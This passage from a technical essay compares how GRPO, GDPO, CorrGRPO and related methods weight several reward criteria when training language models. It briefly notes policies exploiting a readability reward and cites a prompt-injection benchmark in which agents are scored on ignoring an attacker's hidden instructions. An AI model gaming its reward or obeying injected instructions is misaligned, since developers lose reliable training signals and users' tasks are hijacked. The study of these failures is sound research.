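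The effective weights also change as the policy learns. When a group contains both passes and failures on a yes-or-no criterion, the criterion's effective weight is lowest if half the responses pass. The weight rises from there as the policy meets the criterion more often, then drops to zero once every response in the group passes. In a large group, the arcsine result for pass-or-fail rewards applies to each criterion separately, so training maximises $\sum_k 2w_k \arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$ instead of $\sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of meeting criterion $k$.

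For yes-or-no criteria the shift is limited, as it is for a single pass-or-fail reward. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate that in groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. They also show that the divisor can vary far more with fractional scores. They trained a model to recommend films, and one version of the reward for each film was the share of respondents to a request who had named it. If 40 people responded and the rewards in a group varied only because of one film, that film earned the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named it. One run with this reward diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the recommendation lists, so they treat the calculation as a worst case.

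### When a judge's mistake is the only difference

Suppose that all 16 responses meet a criterion but the judge wrongly fails one. Without the mistake, the criterion would have dropped out of the update. With it, the mean is 15/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the failed response gets a standardised score of

$$\frac{0 - 0.9375}{0.242} = -3.87$$

and the other 15 get 0.26 each. (The figure is −3.75 in software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation.) On a criterion that half the group meets, a real failure scores −1.

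Dividing by the standard deviation causes only part of this amplification. Subtracting the mean alone would give the lone failure −0.94, compared with −0.5 for a failure in an evenly split group, and the division then roughly doubles the ratio between them. The effect on the total can still be severe. Suppose the other criterion is correctness, weighted equally, and half the responses are correct. If the misjudged response is one of the correct ones, its advantage is $1 - 3.87 = -2.87$, the lowest in the group. An incorrect response that passed the second criterion gets −0.74, even though a plain sum would have given the two responses the same reward.

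Mistakes like this may be common. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared the verdicts of 18 language models with human labels on 2,458 rubric items. They averaged each model's accuracy on items that the output met and its accuracy on items that it didn't. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents' work. Smaller models did worse, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring 85.6% and 72.3%. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each good response, independently of the others, the chance that it wrongly fails at least one of 16 is 56%. At a rate of 1.3%, which is how often single verdicts differed from the consensus in Yazdani and colleagues' data, the chance is 19%.

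Consistent mistakes by the judge again do more damage than random ones. If the judge misses a warning whenever it is worded unusually, training pushes the policy strongly away from that wording on the prompts where the policy otherwise reliably meets the criterion.

### When a large variance is signal

A criterion can vary a lot because the responses really differ or because the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) separates the two by writing each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The share of the variance that is signal is then

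$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Standardising gives every criterion a variance of 1, regardless of how much of that variance is signal rather than error. Suppose two criteria both have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their true values have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05. Then 90% of the first criterion's variance is signal, but only 20% of the second's. Adding the raw scores would give the more reliable criterion more influence, and standardising removes that advantage.

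The same thing happens to a yes-or-no criterion as the policy learns to satisfy it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a judge's errors shrink the gap between the average standardised scores of good and bad responses to $(1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}})/\sigma$, where $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ is the rate of false failures, $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ is the rate of false passes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If both error rates are 5%, the formula gives the following shares of signal.

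| Responses that truly meet the criterion | Share of variance that is signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 14% |

Effective weights therefore rise as the verdicts become less informative. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. For a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

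In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, removing the division by the standard deviation raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 57.0% to 61.2%. The reward came from a reward model, whose scores are often close together and noisy. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. These runs used a single reward, but the argument applies to each criterion that an algorithm standardises separately.

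In the bandit experiment, by contrast, the most variable reward was mostly noise, so reducing its influence helped. In the translation experiments, the most variable reward was the easiest to exploit. In Joarder and colleagues' experiment, it was the model's confidence, which drove accuracy to zero when used alone. The clearest successes of separate standardisation therefore all come from cases where the most variable reward should have had less influence. But if correctness varies widely and a formatting score barely moves, standardising them separately shifts weight from correctness to formatting.

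A developer can't tell from the standard deviation alone which case applies. Scoring the same responses several times reveals random error, which was small in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, but finding consistent errors requires comparing the scores with human labels or another trusted check.

### Fixed rescaling and other safeguards

A simpler remedy is to divide each criterion by a constant $s_k$, such as its standard deviation over a large sample of prompts:

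$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{s_k}\,(c_{ik} - \bar c_k)$$

This puts the criteria on comparable scales but keeps their relative weights the same for every prompt. If all the responses score almost the same on a graded criterion, that criterion has almost no effect.

Ichihara and colleagues tested a version of this, using means and standard deviations estimated in advance from older translation data. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led the model to exploit the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. They object to fixed values because scores differ by type of text. For example, the Llama model's average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media. But subtracting the group mean, as in the formula above, removes these differences in average. The standard deviations differed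 across the four types of text by a factor of 1.4 for readability and 2.0 for BLEURT, so one well-chosen constant for each criterion would have been off by no more than about 40%.

The film study also compared the two kinds of scaling, using a single yes-or-no reward for each recommended title. The baseline method scored higher with group-level scaling in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and higher with batch-level scaling in the other four. Most of the differences were under half a point. No experiment here makes the same comparison for a long rubric scored by a judge.

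A scaling constant estimated before training can become outdated as the policy changes, though a slowly updated average would avoid this. The scores in a rubric of only yes-or-no items already share a scale, so a developer can add them up. Rescaling matters more when a reward combines yes-or-no scores with word counts, readability scores or the output of a reward model.

Others keep group-level standardisation and add safeguards. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, standardise a criterion only if its reliability is at least 0.8 and its standard deviation exceeds 5% of its range, and they limit the results to between −5 and 5. These rules stop tiny differences in graded scores from dominating. However, the standard-deviation rule and the limits don't exclude or limit a single false failure among 16 yes-or-no verdicts, because the verdicts' standard deviation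 is 24% of their range and the failure's standardised score is −3.87. Only the reliability rule could exclude such a criterion, and it depends on someone having measured how often the judge is wrong.

Bai and colleagues replace standardisation with a method based on the ranks of the scores and the gaps between neighbouring scores. It compresses large gaps, so one extreme score has less influence. It then rescales the gaps to add up to 1, so scores in a group that differ only slightly still spread over the full range. On a small model, switching from GDPO to this method raised the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 78.6 to 81.7, and a creative-writing score from 24.0 to 27.5. Both creative-writing scores are below the 30.1 that the model scored before training.

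## Different score profiles with the same total

GRPO adds up a response's scores before comparing it with the rest of the group, so two responses with the same total get the same advantage even if they met different criteria. *GDPO*, a paper by researchers at Nvidia and academic colleagues, argues that this loses information and makes training worse. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), is not a form of DPO. It standardises the scores for each criterion before adding them.

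### The argument against adding first

The argument starts with two responses scored on two equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table gives their advantages under three methods. The examples in this section use the paper's standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
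| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response leads by one criterion or by two. The paper objects that a two-criterion lead should produce a stronger update.

The division by the standard deviation causes this, not the addition. The last two columns differ only by a constant factor of 1.41, so with two responses and pass-or-fail criteria, GDPO is the same as GRPO without the division, except for step size. The example therefore supports Dr. GRPO as much as GDPO.

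*GDPO* acknowledges that dropping the division helps in this case, then counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce in larger groups. Dropping the division adds only a few, while GDPO produces many more, and the gap grows with the number of responses or criteria.

A higher count helps only if the extra distinctions reflect something the developer cares about, because adding a random number to every reward would raise the count too. GDPO also discards some information that a plain sum keeps, because standardising a graded criterion hides how far apart the scores were.

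### The steps of GDPO

GDPO computes advantages in three steps. As in MO-GRPO, it first standardises the scores on each criterion within the group and then takes their weighted sum, $S_i$, for each response.

The third step standardises these sums again, this time over every response to every prompt in the training batch:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

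The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The standardised scores sum to zero in every group, so the batch mean is already zero and the last step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This can't change the order of the responses or the relative weight of two groups.

Without this step, advantages would grow with the number of criteria. The sum of $K$ uncorrelated standardised criteria, each with a weight of 1, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$, so nine criteria would produce advantages three times as large as a single criterion would. In the paper, some runs without this step failed to converge.

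Dividing by the batch standard deviation also enlarges the remaining differences when most groups have no variation. If only a quarter of the groups vary, and the sums in those groups have a standard deviation of 1, the batch standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles their advantages.

### When GDPO separates equal totals

The paper gives an example with three responses to show that GDPO keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. The responses score (1, 1, 0) on the first criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although the paper states otherwise. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so they cancel.

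The same thing happens whenever two criteria have equal weight and every response has the same total. If one response scores higher than another on one criterion, it scores lower by the same amount on the other, so each response's two standardised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

GDPO can assign different advantages to responses with the same total score when another response in the group has a different total. Suppose a developer weights correctness and brevity equally, and the policy produces one short wrong answer, two long correct answers and one long wrong answer. The first three answers each meet one criterion, so they have the same total, while the long wrong answer meets neither and has a lower total.

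| Response | Short | Correct | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO ranks A above B and C because only one response is short, while two are correct. It divides each score by that score's standard deviation, which is 0.50 for brevity and 0.58 for correctness, so brevity has an effective weight of 2.00 and correctness 1.73. If two responses had been short and one correct, the correct one would have had the highest advantage.

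With three criteria, GDPO can give responses different advantages even when their totals are all the same. Suppose two of four responses meet only the first criterion, one meets only the second and one meets only the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. GDPO gives −0.13 to each of the first two and 0.13 to each of the other two, again favouring the rarer successes.

### Should equal totals count as equal?

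If the weights accurately reflect the developer's priorities, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages. RLOO needs only each response's total to give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected weighted sum, so a developer who wants to maximise that sum loses no relevant information by adding the scores first.

The lay summary of *GDPO* notes that GRPO can treat an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one as equally good. Few developers would want this result, which comes from weighting brevity as heavily as correctness. GDPO doesn't reliably correct it, and in the table above, GDPO gives the brief, wrong response the highest advantage.

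A better argument for GDPO is that developers rarely choose weights precisely, and the policy may learn more from a rare success than from a common one. If half the responses meet a criterion, the policy will produce plenty more examples to learn from, but if only one in 16 does, a stronger update makes better use of that example. Learning more from rare successes is a reasonable aim, but it differs from maximising the weighted sum. GDPO also gives the same emphasis to rare failures on criteria the policy almost always meets, where there is less to gain.

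In a small group of responses, chance partly determines which criterion is met less often. Suppose the policy meets each of two criteria half the time, independently. In a group of four responses, the number of successes will often differ between the two criteria. GDPO will then favour one criterion on this prompt and perhaps the other on the next, although the policy is equally good at both.

### Tool calling

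The clearest results in *GDPO* come from tool calling, in which a model answers a request by choosing a function and filling in its parameters. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. One reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how well the function names, parameter names and values matched the correct ones. The table gives average scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five training runs.

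| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both measures at both model sizes, by 1.7 to 2.6 points in accuracy and 0.6 to 4.3 points in format. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so GDPO may have helped by putting the two on a common scale rather than by distinguishing profiles with the same total. Rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 and training with GRPO would test this.

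The run without division by the standard deviation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's theory. Dropping the division slightly increases the number of distinct advantages, yet the model never learned the format. The relative size of the two rewards can't explain why this run did so much worse than GRPO, because dropping the division doesn't change the order of responses within a group.

A likelier explanation is the weight each group gets in training. When four responses differ only in format, their rewards differ by at most 1, compared with up to 6 when correctness varies. GRPO's division puts both kinds of group on the same scale, and without it the groups that differ only in format barely affect training. The same rescaling made a tiny bonus dominate training in Wang's household tasks, but here it probably preserved the influence of a useful criterion.

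### Mathematics and coding

The mathematics experiment is a fairer test of the theory because both criteria were pass-or-fail and equally weighted. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, then results on AIME, where GDPO's accuracy lead was largest.

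| Model | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, GDPO | AIME accuracy, GRPO | AIME accuracy, GDPO | AIME responses over the limit, GRPO | AIME responses over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.8% | 55.0% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.3% | 68.9% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.6% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

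GDPO kept more responses within the limit than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten of them, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GRPO's wins were all on the two larger models, where the average difference in accuracy was well under a point. On AIME, GDPO's lead on those models amounted to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

The smallest model accounts for most of the gain. Under both methods, it learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to decline and its longest responses grew sharply, so its low scores may partly reflect a run that was starting to fail.

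Before training, the models' accuracy on AIME was 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%, but 71% to 92% of their responses exceeded the length limit. Training with either method shortened the responses but lowered accuracy, and GDPO lowered it less.

GDPO's effective weights may explain its tighter control of length. Once nearly every response is short enough, a rare violation gets a large negative score, which creates a strong incentive to eliminate the last few. This would happen even if all responses with the same total had the same profile.

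For the coding experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 24,000 problems. In the first version, they rewarded the share of tests passed and gave a length reward only to code that passed them all. In the second, they also rewarded code that ran without errors. The table averages the results over four benchmarks.

| Criteria and method | Tests passed | Responses over the limit | Programs with errors |
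|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two criteria, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three criteria, GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three criteria, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two criteria, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO with responses of about the same length. With three, the two methods passed almost equal numbers of tests, and GRPO was level or slightly ahead on three of the four benchmarks, but GDPO's responses were shorter and had fewer errors. Adding the third criterion seems to have shifted the emphasis between criteria more than it increased GDPO's overall lead. The paper's theory might suggest a larger lead with three criteria, because the number of distinct advantages increases with the number of criteria.

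### Keeping the sum and changing the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that divides it. Two responses in a group that have the same total therefore still get the same advantage.

Their starting point is that GRPO's standard deviation depends on how the criteria vary together. If the scores already include their weights, and $\rho_{kj}$ is the correlation between criteria $k$ and $j$ within the group, the standard deviation of the total is

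$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma_k\,\sigma_j\,\rho_{kj}}$$

When criteria rise and fall together, $\sigma$ is larger and a given lead over the group mean produces a smaller advantage. Hu and colleagues consider this useful, because two criteria that always agree provide little more information than one. Their concern is that the criteria with the largest spread determine most of $\sigma$. CorrGRPO therefore removes the individual standard deviations and keeps only the correlations:

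$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\rho_{kj}} + \epsilon}$$

Each criterion's correlation with itself is 1, and a criterion drops out if every response in the group scores the same on it. In the brevity example, the correlation between the two criteria across the four responses is −0.58. The denominator is therefore 0.92, so A, B and C each get 0.27 and D gets −0.82.

CorrGRPO changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, but within a group its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a constant. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of criteria on different scales. In Hu and colleagues' illustration, one of three rewards varies about nine times as much as each of the others and accounts for 91% of GRPO's denominator. CorrGRPO reduces that reward's influence on the denominator, but the reward still largely decides which responses have the highest totals. Duplicate criteria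 also still count twice in the ranking.

### CorrGRPO's results

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on code generation, using seven weighted rewards for format, syntax, compilation, running without errors, passing every test, speed and similarity to a reference solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes on 2,641 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

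| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters. CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size. Its largest gain was on the 228 test problems from the same source as the training data, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1%, compared with 15.8% under GRPO. However, fewer of that model's programs ran without errors (80.7%, compared with 85.5%).

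A further experiment suggests how noisy these scores are. Hu and colleagues replaced the divisor in GDPO's batch step with their correlation formula. This change multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, which should make little difference with an optimiser such as Adam, yet the average score fell by 0.7 points and one benchmark score by 2.4. GDPO's 1.6-point lead over GRPO could therefore be chance. CorrGRPO's 4.2-point lead over GRPO is harder to attribute to chance, though adding the same formula to DAPO raised the average by only 0.2 points.

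The reason for CorrGRPO's gains is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues point out that the policy's outputs often stayed more varied during training, which leaves more room to discover better answers. But CorrGRPO also gives more weight to groups whose totals vary widely, as Dr. GRPO does. The main experiments don't include Dr. GRPO, so they can't show whether using the correlations works better than just dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

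CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on most measures in a test of agents facing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agent earned one point for completing the user's task and one for not carrying out the attacker's. An agent that did nothing therefore scored the same as one that carried out both tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested three models on Agent Security Bench, which was not part of the training, and combined both goals into one score. CorrGRPO raised this score from 14.9% to 18.1% on the first model, from 31.4% to 47.9% on the second and from 57.4% to 58.6% on the third. Training can evidently improve both goals without distinguishing between score profiles with the same total, although this experiment did not include GDPO.

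### When criteria conflict

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) criticises the behaviour that Hu and colleagues want to keep. When criteria conflict, their scores partly cancel in the total, so $\sigma$ shrinks. GRPO then turns small differences between totals, which may be noise, into large advantages. The paper gives this as one reason for using GDPO, where each criterion has its own denominator.

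This objection applies to CorrGRPO too, and in one case the effect is much worse. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.2, half the responses are correct but long, and half are short but wrong. The correlation between the two scores is −1, so the correlations sum to zero. The published code adds $10^{-6}$ to this sum before taking the square root, so the denominator is 0.001. The totals are 0.2 above or below the mean, so the advantages are 200 and −200, compared with about 1 and −1 under GRPO.

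Hu and colleagues' experiments largely avoided this problem. In the agent test, the weights were equal, so the totals would also have tied and the advantages would have been zero. In the coding test, most of the seven criteria tended to improve together. A developer with two conflicting criteria and unequal weights would need a lower limit on the denominator.

GDPO has no such instability. In the same group, each response's standardised scores for correctness and brevity are again equal and opposite, and the weight on correctness is 0.4 larger than the weight on brevity. The correct responses therefore get an advantage of about 0.4 and the wrong ones about −0.4 before the batch step.

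### Independent tests of GDPO

Two other teams found that standardising each criterion first was much better than standardising the sum. One of them, Joarder and colleagues, trained on mathematics problems without correct answers. Both of the runs they compared also penalised the small share of tokens that most reduced the variety of the policy's outputs. Separate standardisation doesn't guarantee stable training, however. When they kept it but removed the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260, although a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the same way still scored 80.4% at step 340.

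The other test comes from Apple. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, using three equally weighted rewards between 0 and 1. The first reward, precision, was the share of a caption's statements that were correct and referred to something visible. The second, recall, was the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covered. The third measured clarity, fluency and coherence. The table compares the two ways of standardising on three captioning benchmarks. Higher scores are better on all three, including CapArena, where scores can be negative.

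| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Standardising the sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Standardising each reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Standardising the sum left the model worse than before training on all three benchmarks. The two methods differ by almost 60 points on CapArena. This is far more than the apparent noise, since what seems to be the same model scored −12.0 in one of the paper's tables and −19.0 in another.

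Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to GRPO treating different score profiles with the same total alike. They prove that, when the other responses are fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total score. This follows directly from using a weighted sum and doesn't explain why this model got worse.

Unequal spread among the rewards is another possible cause. The language reward dropped to zero when a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference, so it could vary sharply within a group. Short captions also contain fewer mistakes, which raises precision. Captions became shorter under the summed reward, which is consistent with recall having too little influence. As in Joarder and colleagues' experiment, the benefit may have come from balancing the rewards rather than from distinguishing score profiles with the same total.

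*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports four failed attempts to standardise criteria separately. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a search agent that looks up information over several turns. The reward covered the answer's accuracy, its support in the retrieved text, cost, redundant searches and unnecessary actions. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from Nvidia's, but both centre on standardising each reward component within the group before combining them.

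The first attempt failed, and the second was unstable. The third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None matched an earlier system that used a single combined reward.

Verma blames correlations between the components, which supposedly made their gradients cancel. Correlation alone wouldn't cause cancellation, since positively correlated criteria push the policy in the same direction. Verma's other explanation, that the accuracy signal became diluted, is more convincing. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted components, accuracy would account for only a fifth of the variance in the advantage. If better answers also required more searching, the cost and action penalties would counteract the accuracy signal.

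These failures are weak evidence against GDPO. Verma gives few measurements, and one of the four runs stopped because it ran out of memory. The successful system also differed in other ways. It gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct, and it used a separate technique to keep the policy's outputs varied. GDPO still seems usable for search tasks, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. But the risk Verma describes is real for a long rubric, where standardising every minor criterion can leave the most important one with only a small share of the update.

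## Making one criterion matter more than another

A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity would normally give correctness a larger weight, but this often has less effect than expected. The main alternatives are to reward brevity only in correct answers, set a minimum level for one criterion, or change the weights during training.

### When a smaller weight changes almost nothing

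*GDPO* tested fixed weights by repeating its mathematics experiment on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
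|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight changed the share of over-long responses by less than a percentage point. Even at a quarter of the original weight, at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit.

A weight affects the best policy only where the criteria compete. For a given problem, let $p_L$ be the policy's chance of a correct answer when it writes at length, and $p_S$ its chance when it stays within the limit. If the length weight is $w$, a long response earns $p_L$ on average and a short one earns $p_S + w$. Writing a short response therefore pays whenever

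$$w > p_L - p_S$$

With a brevity weight of $w = 1$, staying short gives the higher expected reward on practically every problem. With $w = 0.5$, it still does unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which happens on few problems. To get the policy to write more on hard problems, a developer has to set $w$ below the drop in accuracy that staying short causes on those problems.

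The policy also learns brevity faster than correctness. When the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, only their length distinguishes them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the length weight, as it cancelled the weight on the small bonus in Wang's household tasks. GDPO keeps the length weight, but the effective weight on brevity rises as long responses become rare. This rise can offset the effect of halving the weight the developer set.

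### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A gate gives credit for one criterion only if the response does well enough on another. With a threshold $t$ on criterion $l$, the gated score on criterion $k$ is

$$\tilde c_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } c_l \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the *GDPO* experiments, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. With equal weights, a short correct response earns 2, a long correct one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0 regardless of length.

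The gate also changes which problems the policy should answer briefly. The average reward for a short response is now $p_S(1 + w)$, which is higher than the average for a long one when $w > p_L/p_S - 1$. The table applies both conditions to two invented problems.

| Problem | Accuracy when long | Accuracy when short | Brevity pays without the gate if | Brevity pays with the gate if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
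| Easy | 95% | 90% | $w > 0.05$ | $w > 0.06$ |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | $w > 0.40$ | $w > 2.00$ |

With a weight of 1, the ungated reward favours short responses to both problems. The gated reward favours them only on the easy one.

The AIME results with the gate fit this calculation:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
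| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training. The share of over-long responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of over-long responses from 2.1% to 29.2%. On the easier MATH problems, only 1.4% of GDPO's responses and 2.7% of GRPO's were over-long.

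Across all five benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% but left GRPO's at 68.3%. GRPO also improved with a lower length weight, averaging 70.0% at a weight of 0.75, with 14.6% of responses over the length limit. GDPO with a weight of 0.25 averaged 71.2%, with 13.8% over the limit, so its advantage was about one percentage point when similar shares of responses exceeded the limit.

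*GDPO* concludes that weights have a more predictable effect once the gate is in place. This is clearly true for GRPO, where each reduction in the weight produced more long responses. Under GDPO, nearly all the change on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75, so the weight still gave little fine control.

Rewarding brevity only when the response is correct has two drawbacks. The policy earns no reward for brevity on problems it can't solve, so it may give long wrong answers to them. Errors in checking correctness also do more harm, because a correct response that the checker rejects loses the brevity reward as well as the correctness reward.

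In the bicarbonate rubric, gating every other item on the recommended dose would cut the dangerous answer's reward from 0.45 to zero and leave the safe answer's at 0.55. But a strict gate can work badly with rubrics. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline in which hard rules could veto a response's reward. On all three models trained, its average score over six benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.3 points below that of an equally weighted sum. One likely reason is that responses that fail the gate all receive the same low reward, so improving on the other criteria doesn't raise it. A gate is safest when the policy often passes it and a program can check it.

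### Setting a floor instead of a weight

Often a developer knows what level of a criterion is acceptable but not what weight would produce it. Constrained optimisation lets the developer specify the level directly. If $J_0$ is the average score on the main criterion and $J_k$ the average on criterion $k$, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_0(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\theta) \ge d_k \ \text{ for every constrained criterion } k$$

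where $d_k$ is the floor. The standard method adds a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_k$ for each floor. A multiplier is a weight that the algorithm adjusts itself. The policy maximises

$$J_0(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_k(\theta) - d_k\big)$$

and after each batch the algorithm updates the multipliers. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a version for GRPO, with the rule

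$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(d_k - \bar c_k)\big)$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is the batch average on criterion $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each criterion and trains on $A_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$.

Suppose the developer wants at least 90% of the warfarin answers to stay under 40 words, and only 70% do. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weight on brevity rises by 0.1 after the batch. If 95% of the answers are short enough, the weight falls by 0.025. Because the weight falls once the policy passes the 90% floor, an easy criterion like brevity need not reach 100%, and the policy can give longer answers where they improve correctness.

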